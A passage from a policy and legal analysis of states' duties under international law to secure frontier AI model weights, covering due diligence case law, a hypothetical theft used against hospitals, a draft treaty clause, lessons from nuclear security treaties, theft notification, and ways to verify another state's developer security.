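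In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in Washington State. The arbitrators ruled in 1941 that a state may not permit its territory to be used in a way that causes such harm in another state. This rule applies only if the harm is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing.

The knowledge requirement comes from *Corfu Channel* (1949), which the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, decided after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The court held Albania responsible, without determining who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. A state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights, but control of the territory alone does not prove that the state knew.

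In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on a shared river, the ICJ ruled that a state must adopt good rules, enforce them vigilantly against private operators as well as public ones, and assess the risks before a project goes ahead. Argentina did not prove harmful pollution, but the court still found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly about its plans. A state can therefore break the procedural part of the duty without causing any damage.

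The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) apply the duty to prevent harm to any lawful activity that could seriously harm another country. The commission, a UN body of legal experts, wanted states to require prior authorisation for such activities, including those with a small chance of causing a disaster, which describes the most dangerous frontier models. But the articles cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, so they fit stolen software poorly, and states have never turned them into a treaty.

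The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is the clearest of these texts on private companies. The court found that states must regulate the companies under their jurisdiction, and that a state that neglects this duty is responsible for its own neglect, without any need to show that the company acted on the state's behalf. The court also accepted that voluntary standards can help determine how much care a state owes. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, so a later court would have to decide whether to extend its reasoning to AI.

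### Knowledge, capacity, seriousness and effort

What a state has to know depends on which version of the duty applies. Under *Corfu Channel*, it must know about the harmful act itself. Many governments, including those of Austria and Norway, would also hold a state responsible if it should have known. Norway thinks it is easier to show that a state should have known when attackers use familiar malware than when they use sophisticated new tools. A skilled theft of weights could easily go unnoticed. In the environmental cases, a state only has to know about the risk. The US government could hardly deny knowing about that risk after IFP's warning in 2026.

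The ICJ expects more from states with more money and expertise. It also considers which technologies are available and what they cost. A government can reasonably require developers to keep weights off laptops, because this is cheap and easy, but it could not yet require SL5, which no developer has reached.

The seriousness of a risk depends on both the probability and the size of the harm, and a state must take more care as the danger grows. If a developer discovers a new dangerous ability while testing a model, its government would therefore have to take more care, and the developer's own risk would also rise.

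Finally, a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but it is not required to succeed. The ICJ described prevention as an obligation of conduct in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia (2007), and it took the same approach to climate change. If a government made its developers meet SL3 and inspected them properly, it would not be in breach even if a gang stole the weights through an unknown software flaw.

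### The dispute over cyberspace

Some governments doubt that due diligence is a binding rule when the harm travels through computer networks. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed to a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. Two years later, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, treated the duty as binding, with no dissent among its experts. Under its reading, a state must act against an operation it knows or should know about but does not have to prevent attacks in general, so the duty is little help against a theft that takes a few hours.

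The table shows governments' positions. Argentina's comes from *Drawing the Cyber Baseline*, and the others come from *Due diligence*, a collection of official positions compiled by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

| Position | Governments |
|---|---|
| A binding duty applies | The African Union's 55 members jointly; Australia, Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland |
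| Undecided, or wants more clarity | Canada, New Zealand, Singapore |
| No binding rule so far | Argentina, Israel, United Kingdom, United States |

The two countries with the most frontier developers are closer than this suggests. The United States has not found enough state practice to establish a general duty, but it believes a state must take reasonable steps once someone notifies it of harmful activity coming from its territory. China's 2021 statement uses mandatory language to bar states from knowingly allowing their territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security or interests, although it doesn't use the term due diligence.

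The UK government argues that state practice cannot yet support a binding rule because states have called the 2015 norm non-binding. Canada, which is still studying the question, says that agreeing on a voluntary norm doesn't rule out a legal duty alongside it. Canada's argument is logically stronger, but a customary rule still needs evidence that states follow it as law, and some of the states most active in cyberspace deny that the rule exists.

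Israel warns against borrowing from environmental law, because a government usually controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, while cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. That is a good reason not to hold a state responsible for every hacker whose traffic crosses its networks, but the objection is much weaker for frontier weights. A frontier developer is more like the power plant in this respect, because a handful of known companies keep the weights in large buildings that a government can license and inspect.

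Coco and de Souza Dias argue in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* that a patchwork of existing protective duties already applies to states. They criticise the whole debate for assuming that states owe no diligence unless they have agreed to a special cyber rule. Relying on existing duties is probably the most promising approach for a country harmed by stolen weights, because it would not have to prove a new rule. It would still have to fit its case to duties that courts made for other problems, each with its own conditions.

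### Stolen weights and hospitals

Suppose a company in state A trains a model that is very good at hacking. Criminals break in, copy the weights and train away the model's refusals. They run it on rented chips in state B and use it to encrypt hospital records in state C, and patients die. No government helped the criminals, and the question is whether A owes C anything.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 07* considers a similar case, in which thieves take hacking tools from a state's intelligence services and a foreign military unit uses them in a worldwide ransomware campaign. Its analysis lists six conditions that must all hold for a breach of due diligence. The table applies these conditions to the hospitals.

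| Condition | Does it hold for state A? |
|---|---|
| Someone acts against the victim state's rights | Probably, if the attack on the hospitals is the act in question |
| The act comes from or through the state's territory | Doubtful; the theft happened in A, but the attack came from B |
| The act would have been unlawful if the state had done it | Yes, for an attack on hospitals |
| The consequences are serious | Yes; patients died |
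| The state knew or should have known | A knew of the risk, but perhaps not of the theft |
| The state could act but did not take all feasible measures | Depends on A's rules and how well it enforced them |

CCDCOE concludes that a breach would be hard to establish in its scenario, mainly because the leak was a remote cause of the damage and no general rule forbids a state from transferring its hacking tools. C's case is stronger than that one on seriousness but weaker on control, because a private company held the weights.

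A similar case arose in 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across England using a tool apparently stolen from America's National Security Agency. Britain blamed North Korea and made no public legal claim against the United States. This is weak evidence about the law, since an ally may have many reasons to stay quiet, but A's lawyers would certainly cite it.

State A would say that the criminals chose to attack the hospitals, and that it neither helped them nor knew what they planned. It could add that the stolen model may have made no difference, because open-weight models are only months behind and the criminals could have waited to download one just as good. Investigators might be unable to establish which model the attackers used. A would also argue that it had broken no agreed standard, since governments have never agreed how secure weights must be. If its company's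 security was roughly the same as its competitors', A could argue that it had done what any reasonable government would do.

C would reply that theft and misuse are the very reasons to guard weights, so a thief's decision to misuse them cannot excuse poor security. Britain had to pay for the *Alabama* even though Confederate crews sailed it. That comparison gives C only limited support, because Britain had received warnings about that particular ship and, unlike A, had agreed by treaty (in 1871) to let arbitrators judge it by three specific rules.

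Even without an agreed standard, C could cite the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, because the ICJ accepts that voluntary standards are relevant. These would not settle whether A should have required SL3 or SL4, but they would help C in the easy cases. For example, if the thieves found the weights on a researcher's laptop and A had no rule against keeping them there, C could show that A had allowed something that every serious account of weight security rejects.

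A's domestic law would therefore matter a great deal. If A were the United States, its record would be mixed. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Washington is sticking to self-regulation for major developers, and the White House Accord leaves out weight security. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights. But a company can publish a poor plan, and *Pulp Mills* requires a state to regulate the activity and enforce its rules, so disclosure alone probably isn't enough for a model that can shut down hospitals.

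Even if C proved a breach, it might receive no compensation. Under the ICJ's approach, a state can be responsible for failing to regulate whether or not the failure caused harm, but to obtain compensation, C would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between A's failure and the damage. Other causes, such as the criminals' own actions, would not automatically defeat the claim, but the court would not presume a link either. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that proper efforts would have prevented it. C would face the same difficulty if a better-guarded company might also have lost its weights.

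The *Alabama* arbitrators also limited what a victim can recover. They compensated the United States for ships and cargoes but refused its claims for the costs of a longer war and higher insurance. At best, C could probably expect compensation for the direct damage to its hospitals and patients, but not for wider losses such as a fall in investment.

C's best argument may be that A failed to warn other countries after the theft. Suppose the company told A's government, which kept quiet for a month to spare the company embarrassment. A then knew that criminals had a dangerous model and could easily have warned other countries. With a warning, the hospitals might have had time to fix their systems or disconnect old machines. Albania lost in *Corfu Channel* partly because it gave no warning. Governments disagree about how far the duty to warn extends in cyberspace. Austria thinks due diligence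 requires at least informing the victim, while Italy thinks a state should share relevant information but has no general obligation to do so. A could also object that it did not know whom the criminals would attack.

A would probably owe C nothing for the theft alone if A had reasonable rules and enforced them. If A had no rules, or hid a theft it knew about, C would have a respectable case that A had breached an obligation, but a much weaker case for compensation. C might have nowhere to take either case, because the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. C could complain publicly or retaliate, but to retaliate lawfully, it would also have to show that A broke a binding rule.

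### What a treaty clause would add

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts. A clause on weights could be one of the less ambitious results. It would bind its parties whatever they think about customary law in cyberspace. Britain similarly accepted the three rules for the arbitration in the 1871 treaty while denying that they had been law when the *Alabama* sailed. The United States and China could also agree on future duties without settling what they already owe. States have done this for other dangerous things through the nuclear security conventions and UN Security Council Resolution 1540.

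In plain words, a clause might read as follows:

1. Each party will make everyone who holds protected weights under its jurisdiction secure them to the current standard. This includes its own armed forces and intelligence services.
2. An expert body will set the standard. It will name the attackers that holders must be able to stop, list minimum measures, and revise both as attackers improve, with time allowed for construction.
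3. Each party will license holders, arrange independent audits, and penalise holders that fall short.
4. A party that learns of a theft or leak will tell the other parties within 72 hours what the model can do, and will help them limit the damage.
5. No party will steal another party's protected weights, or knowingly accept or use stolen ones.
6. A party that neglects these duties is in breach even if nobody steals anything. A party that fulfils them is not in breach merely because a thief succeeds.
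7. If someone steals weights while a party is neglecting its duty to secure or audit them, that party will pay for the direct harm to other parties, up to an agreed limit, unless it shows that the harm would have happened anyway.

The treaty would have to define "protected weights" elsewhere. Including armed forces would close the defence gap in the European texts, but governments would resist it for the same reason they wanted the gap.

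In the hospital case, C could compare A's conduct with a written standard instead of arguing about what a reasonable government would do. The audits, which Scholefield and colleagues also want, would supply evidence. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue more generally that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification and independent audits. The clause depends on governments being able to regulate security in this way too.

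The duty to warn may do the most good for the least money. It applies as soon as a party's government learns of a theft, so C could find out that criminals had the model before an attack. The notice should describe what the model can do but leave out how the thieves got in, since other developers may have the same weakness. A government could still avoid the deadline by not asking its companies questions, so licences should require companies to report thefts immediately.

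The ban on stealing weights would be new, because international law has no general prohibition on peacetime spying. It would also be the easiest promise to break in secret. Its main value would be to stop a party from openly using a stolen model, or from claiming that taking one was ordinary espionage.

The compensation rule reverses the burden of proof on causation. Under existing law, C has to show that A's failure led to the attack, although A and its company hold most of the evidence. The ICJ allowed for a similar imbalance in *Corfu Channel* by letting Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, because Albania controlled the territory. The proposed rule goes much further, and almost all the liability would fall on the few countries with frontier developers. The United States and China would probably refuse it. Negotiators could drop it and keep the other six points. C would then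 get a prompt warning and a clear test of whether A had broken its promise, but would probably still have to bear its own losses, including hospital costs.

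## What nuclear security treaties show about duties to guard

States have had treaty duties to guard nuclear material since 1987, so the nuclear record is the best evidence on how a duty to guard weights might work. Nuclear safeguards and nuclear security are separate systems, though people who call for an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, often blur them. Under safeguards, international inspectors check that a government has not diverted material to weapons. Nuclear security protects the material from thieves and saboteurs, and each state mostly handles it alone. A duty to guard weights corresponds to nuclear security, where international checks are much weaker.

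### Safeguards and security

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors verify it. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked in 2025. If plutonium is missing from the accounts, the government must explain where it went. The system still depends on access, and the IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026).

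No international inspector has a general right to enter a nuclear plant and test its security. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025), responsibility for nuclear security within a state rests entirely with that state. The agency writes guidance, trains staff and sends advisers, but only when a government asks.

Both systems use material accounting. A missing kilogram leaves the same gap in the records whether the government diverted it or an employee stole it, so counting material for safeguards also helps to detect theft.

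Scher and colleagues modelled their draft AI treaty mostly on nuclear safeguards, with inspectors who locate chips and check how people use them. An inspector could confirm that every chip in a data centre was doing permitted work and still learn almost nothing about whether a spy could copy the model, so a treaty with excellent verification could leave models poorly secured.

The nuclear precedent is weakest for the two countries that matter most in AI, the United States and China. Both are among the five recognised nuclear powers, which accept safeguards only on civilian sites they choose to offer. The main nuclear security convention excludes military material. If the two countries let each other check how they guard their best models, they would be accepting more scrutiny than they do for their nuclear weapons.

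### What each instrument requires

Five instruments make up most of the international system for nuclear security. The table adds safeguards for comparison.

| Instrument | Binding? | What states report | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreements | Yes, for nearly all states without nuclear weapons | Their nuclear material, which inspectors verify | Inspectors' detailed data about sites |
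| Physical protection convention, as amended in 2005 | Yes, for states that join | Their laws, and thefts of material | Anything that could endanger a site's security |
| Resolution 1540 | Yes, for all UN members | Steps they have taken, if they choose to report | Whatever a state leaves out |
| IAEA guidance | No | Nothing | Site security plans that apply it |
| Peer-review missions | No; only on request | Information for the visiting team | The team's findings, unless the host publishes them |
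| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | No; political pledges | Progress on pledges | Details of how sites are guarded |

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979, originally set protection levels only for international transport. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, governments extended it because they feared large-scale terrorism after 11 September 2001. The *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, published by the Centre for International Law, also requires parties to protect civilian material and facilities at home. Each party must pass laws, appoint a regulator, license and inspect the operators that hold the material, and have effective sanctions for those that fall short.

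Much of this would suit a weight security clause. For example, the convention's principles include keeping the regulator independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. For AI, this would mean separating the security regulator from the ministry that promotes the country's developers. The principles also base protection on the current threat and the harm a theft could cause, which avoids relying on a fixed list that goes out of date.

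A state does not need outside approval for its view of the threat. Each party applies the principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable" and can exempt material that it reasonably decides does not need the full regime. A party must report the laws it has passed, but it can withhold any information that would endanger its security. A government with good laws can therefore look the same on paper whether its guards are good or bad.

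The convention also deals with theft by criminals rather than by states. Parties must criminalize theft, unlawful possession and related threats, and cannot refuse extradition just because the motive was political. A weight treaty could copy these provisions, and they would help if a criminal gang fled abroad. They would do little against an intelligence service, because no government is likely to extradite its own hackers.

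UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) bound every UN member from the day the council adopted it, without ratification. It requires states to account for, secure and physically protect materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to get such weapons. The resolution says the measures must be "appropriate" and "effective", but it defines neither term.

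Reporting under the resolution is much looser than the duty itself. The council only "calls upon" states to report, and the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* let them choose the format and contents, so even an evasive state can satisfy the rules. First reports were due in October 2004, and in 2022 the council was still calling on states that had never sent one to do so. Other states have sent updates, including Kazakhstan, whose 2019 report is public.

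Resolution 1540 may already apply to some model weights. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology on a national control list that could be used to design or produce a biological weapon. If China's draft export controls took effect and covered a model that could be used this way, the resolution would arguably require China to account for the weights and secure them. This argument is untested, and the Security Council almost certainly did not have AI models in mind when it adopted the resolution in 2004.

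The IAEA's main recommendations on physical protection are voluntary, but American nuclear supply agreements require customers to provide comparable protection. A voluntary standard can therefore become binding as a condition of trade, much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have made access to chips depend on security. The current edition of the recommendations dates from 2011, and experts were still meeting about a revision in 2025. That pace may be tolerable for fences and guards, but it would be far too slow for network security.

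A government can request peer review from the International Physical Protection Advisory Service, a team of foreign experts assembled by the IAEA. The team compares the country's laws and sites with the convention and the guidance, then advises the host. The agency announces missions publicly, subject to confidentiality. It completed five in the year to June 2025. At that rate, visiting each of the amendment's 138 parties once would take almost 28 years, though many have little material to guard.

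Peer review helps a government that wants to find its own weaknesses. It does less to reassure a suspicious rival, because the host decides whether to invite the team and how much to publish. The agency's security work also depends partly on donations, and the *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026) complains of a significant funding shortfall in some of the agency's programmes.

The four Nuclear Security Summits, the first hosted by Barack Obama in 2010, brought national leaders into what had been a technical subject. Countries made their own pledges, alone or in groups, and others would ask about their progress at the next summit two years later. At the 2014 summit, 35 countries promised to meet the aims of the IAEA's recommendations and to host peer reviews. Russia, China, India and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, did not join them at the time, and Russia stayed away from the last summit in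 2016. The summits got quick results from willing governments but had no influence over the others.

### Evidence on results

The best evidence of the nuclear security summits' success is the removal of material that could have been stolen. At the 2016 summit, Obama announced that governments had removed or secured all the highly enriched uranium and plutonium at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, a total of more than 3.8 tons, enough for over 150 nuclear weapons. Some of these efforts began before the first summit in 2010, so the summits do not account for all of this progress. The world also still has well over 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, most of it in military stocks that the summits barely addressed.

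Membership is easier to measure but is weaker evidence. According to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*, 165 parties had joined the convention by July 2025, and 138 of them had joined the amendment. The amendment needed two-thirds of the parties to take effect, which took nearly 11 years, until May 2016. Nicaragua completed the two-thirds, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016). If a weight treaty adopted today took as long, it would come into force in late 2037.

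The figures on theft come mainly from the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. Participating states reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, which NEI Magazine breaks down as follows:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Connected, or probably connected, with trafficking or malicious use | 359 |
| Intent unclear | 1,120 |
| Not connected, or probably not connected, with either | 3,147 |

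Of the total, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. Most of the lost and stolen items were radioactive sources from industry, laboratories and medicine, which can be dangerous but cannot make a nuclear explosion. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* counts 290 incidents of trafficking or malicious intent up to 2019, of which 12 involved highly enriched uranium and 2 involved plutonium. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that most seizures of weapons-usable material amounted to grams, and that the last kilogram-scale seizure was in 1994.

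These numbers are encouraging, but they don't show how much the treaties helped. Seizures reveal only the smugglers who were caught, and nobody knows how many sales succeeded. The totals also depend on whether and when states report incidents. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, but Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) attributes the rise to late reports of older events. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The other 111 may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or chosen not to report them.

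Outsiders often cannot check even the size of a country's stock of nuclear material. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, found that of the countries it surveyed, only Germany and the United Kingdom voluntarily reported their civilian highly enriched uranium for 2023 in their plutonium reports. Governments would probably be at least as secretive about where they keep their best AI models.

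### The duty to report a nuclear theft

Article 5 of the amended convention requires a party to take appropriate steps to report any theft of nuclear material, or a credible threat of one, "as soon as possible" to other states it considers affected and, where appropriate, to the IAEA. If another state asks, parties must also help to recover stolen material, to the maximum feasible extent under their own laws, and ensure its return.

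The duty to give notice is legally binding but leaves a lot of room for delay. The article sets no deadline in hours and no minimum contents for the notice, and the state that lost the material decides who is concerned. Nor does it protect a state that reports promptly from blame, so an embarrassed government has a reason to interpret each of these terms narrowly.

The trafficking database is more specific but entirely voluntary. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023), even a participating state has no obligation to report an incident. States rarely meet the 24-hour target for reporting, partly because a national contact may have to collect facts from police, customs officers and regulators, then get permission to send them abroad.

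A report has two parts. Part 1 gives the date, place, type of incident, the material if known, and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 describes what happened. Participating states normally see both, but the reporting state can withhold Part 2. International organisations such as Interpol get only Part 1, and the public sees totals. Reports omit personal information about those involved, and states are supposed to update them as investigations progress.

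The database is useful for finding patterns and matching seized material to earlier losses, but it is not a warning system. The IAEA has a separate website, staffed around the clock, for urgent messages about nuclear emergencies. A treaty on weights would need both functions, because a country that has to prepare for an attack needs a warning long before investigators have a complete account.

### An equivalent for weights

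The duty should begin when a government has good reason to suspect that someone copied protected weights. The convention's "credible threat" wording is a useful precedent. If the duty began only with proof of theft, it might never begin, since a careful thief would delete the logs.

The clause suggested earlier gives governments 72 hours to warn each other, which is reasonable if the first notice can be short. Developers should have 24 hours to tell their own government, even if they don't yet know what the thief took. Fuller reports could follow after a month and again when the investigation ends. The nuclear database's two-part form makes this easier, because uncertainty about what happened need not delay reporting the basic facts.

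Deciding whom to warn about a theft is harder for weights than for nuclear material. Stolen uranium has to cross particular borders, so a government can guess which neighbours to warn. Someone with stolen weights can send them anywhere within hours, so every party needs to know. The first notice could go through permanent contact points, or through the US-China incident channel when those two governments are involved. But potential buyers also learn from a wide warning that a powerful model is on the market. All parties should therefore learn what the model can do and how to prepare, but only a smaller group of cyber agencies should get the technical details.

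The first notice should cover:

- which dangerous abilities testers have found in the model
- whether the thief probably has a complete copy, and whether it still refuses harmful requests
- roughly how many chips it takes to run
- when the copying happened, and how sure investigators are
- what hospitals, power companies and other likely targets should do now.

The developer could also share a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, which would let cloud companies recognise an exact copy without having the weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this would catch only thieves who leave the file unaltered.

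Notification is difficult when the thief is another party to the treaty, because telling that party about the theft would reveal that the victim had noticed it, and perhaps how. The victim should still have to warn everyone about the stolen model, but it should be free to withhold its evidence about who took it.

Protection from blame may matter more than the exact reporting deadline. A government that expects a compensation claim has a strong reason to hide a theft, and the compensation rule suggested earlier would strengthen that reason. An agreement could bar other parties from using a prompt notice as evidence of negligence, while letting them prove negligence from audits and other records. A party should face a heavier penalty for hiding a theft than for suffering one. American aviation regulators have long used a similar approach, under which a pilot who reports an unintentional violation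 within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. National regulators could give developers the same protection, because governments would have little to report if developers hid thefts from them.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Nuclear security depends on a physical quantity that can be measured. If a vault should hold 20 kilograms of plutonium and holds 19, something is wrong, even if every camera failed. A thief can steal a model by copying it, which leaves the developer's list of authorised copies correct, so checking the list cannot show that no theft occurred. Counting copies is still worthwhile because it can reveal a forgotten one on an insecure server.

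Police can also recover uranium or plutonium, which ends the danger from that material. In 1994, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, German officers at Munich airport posed as buyers and intercepted about 0.4 kilograms of plutonium that had apparently come from a Russian institute. If they had instead seized a drive holding a model's weights, the smugglers could have kept a perfect copy. A developer could make tiny changes to each authorised copy, which might show where a stolen copy came from, but only after someone found it.

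The convention's duty to recover and return material therefore makes little sense for weights. A weight treaty would have to replace it with duties for each party not to use stolen copies, to remove them from servers in its territory, and to prosecute people who sell them. These duties would limit the spread of stolen weights, though nobody could be sure of ending it.

Nuclear material and model weights also differ in how vulnerable they are during transport. Almost 55% of reported thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material happened during authorised transport, and the share was nearly 70% over the past decade. Weights are easier to protect in transit because a developer can encrypt them, making an intercepted file useless without the key. They are more exposed while a model runs, since ordinary chips need the decrypted numbers. Rules copied from nuclear transport could therefore focus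 too much on transfers and too little on running models.

Model weights are in some ways easier to guard than nuclear material. Highly enriched uranium stays usable in weapons for far longer than any government lasts, while a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones unless a treaty stops progress. A developer can also reduce the number of targets for theft by deleting old checkpoints and serving a model from fewer sites. Countries did something similar through the nuclear security summits when they removed bomb material from research reactors. These steps would make theft of weights less likely, even if rivals could not verify the deletions.

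In other ways, weights are harder to control than nuclear material. Someone who steals weights can rent chips and run the model the same day, without the work of turning stolen uranium into a bomb. Border guards can find uranium with radiation detectors, but a model gives off no radiation. Many companies also publish their models' weights online, while no company can lawfully release plutonium to the public. The theft of centrifuge designs is a closer parallel, because the owner still has the designs after a thief copies them, as with weights.

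Much of the nuclear system would also work for model weights, including licences, an independent regulator, criminal laws and a two-part theft report. The main exception is the stock count, which is the most objective evidence nuclear inspectors have. An inspector of weights would instead have to examine who could access the file, how fast data could leave the building, and whether anyone had tampered with the logs.

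## How one state could check the security of another's developers

Nuclear security gives little guidance on how a government could check that another country's developers keep their weights safe, since even peer review happens only at the host's request. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the state trying to demonstrate its compliance the "Prover" and the state judging the evidence the "Verifier". In an agreement on weights, the Prover has to show that nobody can steal them, even though the Verifier may be the state that most wants to.

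### Why nobody can prove that weights are safe

Weights are secure if no attack within an attacker's means would work. One successful break-in shows that they aren't secure, but failed break-ins don't prove that they are, because nobody can try every attack.

Suppose testers make 20 independent attempts to steal a file and all of them fail. A site where each attempt had a 14% chance of success would still pass this test about one time in 20. A real attacker who was as good as the testers and also made 20 attempts there would get in 95% of the time. To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, the testers would have to make about 300 attempts and fail every time. By RAND's definition, a leading intelligence service can mount more than 100 standard operations a year. If it aimed 100 of them at a site where each had only a 1% chance of success, it would have a 63% chance of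 succeeding at least once.

A developer could persuade a sceptic by explaining its defences, but much of that explanation would also help a thief. Some facts are safe to share. Good encryption protects a message even if everyone knows the method, as long as the key stays secret, and a physical cap on outgoing data still works when the attacker knows about it. Revealing which staff can reach the weights, or what behaviour sets off an alarm, is much more dangerous.

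The Verifier also has a motive to conceal security flaws it finds, because its intelligence service gains if the other side's defences are weak. An inspector from that service who found one might report that everything was in order, so a good report would give the developer little assurance.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control has a similar problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to limit weapons when a deal would save them all money. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. A deal requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement) but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own arms (the security requirement).

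The transparency requirement depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. Cheating then comes to light with probability λ + τ(1 − λ), because a state that succeeds reveals its new weapons to gain leverage. If we leave out the discount for delay, the state complies when

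[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where S is the benefit of the deal that it would lose, G is what it would gain from new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, monitoring has to catch at least 44% of attempts. If G rises to 100, it has to catch 89%. The security requirement sets a maximum for τ, and if the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible.

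Coe and Vaynman describe governments that resisted arms inspections for different reasons. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and what inspectors learned at those sites could have helped a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In the 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because its stocks were dangerously low and it didn't want anyone to know. A government that keeps foreigners out of its data centres might want to preserve its developers' excellent security or hide their terrible security, so a refusal is weak evidence of either.

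In the third case, negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union reached a deal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower checks. At one production site, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

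Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off is worst where other secrets are close to what inspectors have to see. Weights are an extreme case, because inspectors would have to examine the same defences that need to stay secret. The missile sensor suggests that inspectors could reduce the problem by checking what leaves a site while learning as little as possible about the inside.

### Certificates and audits

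Certification is the least intrusive method. Each state would certify its own developers against a common standard and accept the other's certificates. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a certificate. But a certificate is only evidence that someone checked a developer's security measures against the standard on a certain date, so its value depends on the standard and on who did the checking.

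There is no suitable list yet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveys the most widely used standards to find which of their assumptions don't hold for AI. NIST, the American standards agency, has released a first draft on the security of AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as voluntary and as groundwork for later guidelines. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is much stricter, but it has the company's chief security officer or site manager accredit the building. That may be reasonable for a company protecting itself, but a foreign government would insist that someone else do it.

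Certificates are also easy to abuse. A government could pressure the certifier, or have one well-secured site certified while a second copy of the weights sat at a less secure one. Allies can accept some of this risk. About 30 countries, not including China, already accept one another's security certificates for ordinary computer products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, though generally only at the lower levels of assurance.

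Auditors can check the security behind a developer's certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, which would cover information security among other subjects. The dates in the table are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

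| Level | How the auditors work | What they could still miss | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months, mainly through the model's interface | Any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| 2 | Several months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years, with authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
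| 4 | Continuously, in several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

Level 2 should catch ordinary negligence, such as a written policy that nobody follows, which is most of what an audit between allies needs to do. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely even on level 3 when the stakes were very high, and a rival state would be extremely sceptical. They describe level 4 as "treaty-grade" but judged it infeasible at the time of writing.

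The audit levels mainly address companies that might deceive an auditor. Under a treaty, the government itself may deceive auditors, using powers that no company has. It can order employees to lie, declare a building secret, or arrest someone who talks to the auditors. Level 4 would therefore probably require foreign auditors with a right of entry that the host government could not withdraw on the day of an audit. This means the audit that most reassures a rival state also gives it the most information.

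### Attack tests

A team that both governments accept could also try to steal a dummy file, which the developer would make as large as the real weights and fill with random numbers. A successful theft would be the most direct evidence of weakness that any cooperative method can produce, and no real model would be lost. Security firms already do similar work for companies.

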